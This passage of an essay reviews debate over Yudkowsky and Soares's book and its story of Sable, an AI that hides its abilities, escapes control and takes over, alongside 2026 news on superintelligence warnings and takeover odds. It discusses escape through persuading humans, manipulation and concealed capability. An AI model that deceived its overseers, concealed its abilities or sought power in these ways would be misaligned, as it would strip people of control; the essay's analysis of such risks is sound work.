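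*Resources for Part II* says that the story isn't a prediction. It argues that many paths lead to the same outcome, so the outcome is easier to foresee than the path. This is a good answer to critics who attack details that Sable, the AI in the story, could do without. If the cancer plague turned out to be biologically impossible, for example, Sable could look for some other crisis. But the argument doesn't help much when critics attack an assumption that most of the other paths share.

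Alexander objected to the assumption that Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, becomes far more intelligent when it runs on more chips at once, which they call parallel scaling. To him it felt like a deus ex machina, because it turns a world of many gradually improving AIs into one in which a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He wrote that this is exactly where Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with more moderate people, so they should have spent more time justifying it if they think it likely. He also called the story "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He found the plot of *AI 2027*, which he had helped with, duller but more believable, because in it companies gradually hand over the economy to AIs for commercial reasons. He still recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book to ordinary readers.

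Collier's essay in Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible*, made a similar objection to the whole book. She counted two sentences in the book's introduction about fast takeoff, the idea that AI will leap from below human level to far above it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagreed, arguing that if progress is continuous, people get more than one attempt at controlling AI. She is right that the certainty of the book's title is hard to justify without a sudden jump, though a slower process could still end badly. *Contra Collier on IABIED* called her review disappointing and said that Alexander had done better at probing the disagreements without losing sight of the big picture.

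AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video that partly answered Alexander. Its Sable thinks in words, as current models do, runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and retrains itself directly. The writers wanted to show that a risky scenario doesn't need a major breakthrough. Their version shows that the story can be told without parallel scaling, but it leaves open whether many ordinary copies would win so easily, a question Karnofsky had already raised in his argument about numbers.

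Few of these reviewers examined the physical steps. Collier called the book's molecular machines as strong as diamond a "Yudkowsky classic" and said no more about them. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* described the story as near-future science fiction and the book's argument as "not well developed". Transformer questioned why different goals would lead an AI to exterminate us, and Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objected mainly that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want anything.

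Alexander explained why the physical steps no longer seemed worth arguing about. When Yudkowsky began, people said that nobody would be stupid enough to connect an AI to the Internet or let it near a factory, so he learned to describe ingenious escapes. Now that companies routinely connect AIs to everything, Alexander thinks the only reasonable reply to that objection is "lol". He seems to be right about the companies, but he has replaced the strong claim with a different one, in which people give the AI access.

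*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the opposite complaint to the one about implausible details, arguing that no observation could refute stories of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the arguments in the first part of the book carry the case, and they invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. The exercise is useful because an optimist's story also has many details that could be wrong. But sceptics can decline to write one for the same reason that maximalists do, since they may think an AI's plan would fail somewhere without being able to predict where.

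Some readers accepted much of the book but rejected its conclusion about what to do. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, the reviewer expects many opportunities to reduce the risk on the way to superintelligence and thinks most of our effort should go into using them.

### "Intelligence is not magic"

Sceptics often answer these stories with the slogan that intelligence is not magic, which titotal also used about the falling apple. Taken strictly, the slogan is true, because no mind, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or know something for which it has no evidence. Some positions are also hopeless for any player. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* gives the example of a superintelligence that has to play chess with only its pawns and king.

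Maximalists can accept all of this. In *Resources for Chapter 6*, Yudkowsky and Soares list the point about physics among the objections the book answers. The slogan is misleading when people conclude from it that a superintelligence could do nothing very surprising. Aeroplanes obey the laws of physics, but they would have amazed people in the Middle Ages.

Expertium, in *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* (2025), replied to someone who had drawn that conclusion. The essay's argument is that other humans can already do things that seem like magic to most of us, so a superintelligence surely could. Readers of the LessWrong copy had objections to all five of its examples:

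| Person | Feat | Readers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Trevor Rainbolt, who plays an online geography game | Recognised Indonesia from a photo of blue sky and Jordan from its pavement | The video shows only his best guesses |
| Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, a drug lord | Ran his empire from prison | His brother ran it, and he had suitcases of cash for bribes |
| Stephen Wiltshire, an artist | Drew New York on nineteen feet of paper after 20 minutes in a helicopter | A camera could do it |
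| Magnus Carlsen | Played ten people at chess while blindfolded | Good players can do this more easily than outsiders think |
| Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator | Persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender, using only a phone | Surrender was probably in their own interest |

The more general objection was that these people had practised one skill intensely, which isn't the same as being extremely intelligent. Expertium's side had a decent reply. Current language models already know a great deal about many subjects, and an AI that combined several of these abilities would be a very different opponent from a person with one. But an AI would also need practice, and a reader of Alexander's blog pointed out that it could practise manipulation only as fast as it could find people to try it on.

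Guzmán and Voss matter most here because both acted through other people, Guzmán from a prison cell and Voss over a telephone line. Guzmán is weak support for the strong claim, since he already had money and a loyal organisation when he went to prison. A reader offered a better case, the Russian revolutionary Sergei Nechayev, who won over his prison guards by talking to them and used them to contact a terrorist group outside. He never escaped, because the group was planning to assassinate the Tsar and didn't want a prison break to interfere. His case suggests that a prisoner can win allies by talking, but that those allies may have other priorities.

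### "Superintelligence" in 2026

In 2026 the word "superintelligence" spread from this dispute into everyday politics and news. In August the campaign group ControlAI published *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, in which Tolga Bilge and Andrea Miotti based their warning on hacking (Bilge, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI could no longer rule out that one of its AIs had critical hacking abilities, and had reportedly just dismantled the team that assessed such dangers. In September, CBS News reported in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* on Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who believed that out-of-control AI development could kill us all. Later that month, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' appeal at the United Nations to rein in the "superintelligence race" but asked for practical solutions.

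The word "superintelligence" also became vaguer. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, President Trump uses it as another name for AI. In November, after a chatbot that people were already using produced a mathematical result, Elon Musk credited the result to "super intelligence". People who hear the word may therefore think of a mind far beyond ours, a product that companies sell today, or the whole industry.

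In the same month Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, passed on a warning from Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde* (2026) reports that Christiano compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15 per cent over three years. The two figures don't have to conflict, because the coin flip assumes no intervention. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth in place of humans. This would cover both an AI that seized power through a text channel and AIs that people had gradually put in charge.

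Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was arriving, after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, notes that nobody had yet checked the work. Alpöge put the argument on his website, whereas Sable, in the book, hides its ability to solve the same problem.

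ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports Wang's view that AI already has the raw intelligence to outdo people in every field. In his view, it mainly lacks technical set-up, specialised knowledge, context and know-how, which is close to what sceptics have long said. But he also thinks that AI research takes much less intellect than the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI could soon automate it and improve itself. Progress in medicine, weapons and the economy might then become too fast for people to understand or supervise.

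NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* quotes Wang's appeal against a "handover" of society to AI. His post sounds maximalist when he says he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter and more capable than humans in every field. Even there, he doesn't describe an AI that starts with nothing. Wang also has an interest in how people see Meta, which he praised in a follow-up for delaying a model and investing in safety.

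None of these warnings depends on the strong claim. Bilge warns about hacking, Wang warns about automated research and handover, and Christiano's definition leaves the method open. This makes the warnings easier to defend, because nobody has to show how an AI would get a laboratory to build nanobots. But readers who know the word from Yudkowsky may misunderstand them, picturing Sable when the speaker has ordinary companies in mind.

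The politicians who responded to Wang went further. Common Dreams reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that Hinton had said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. A ban would guard against both a sudden takeover and a gradual handover, if countries could enforce it. Wang still wants to build the technology, but called for the whole industry to change course. His plan can work only if people can still correct mistakes once AI is much more capable than they are.
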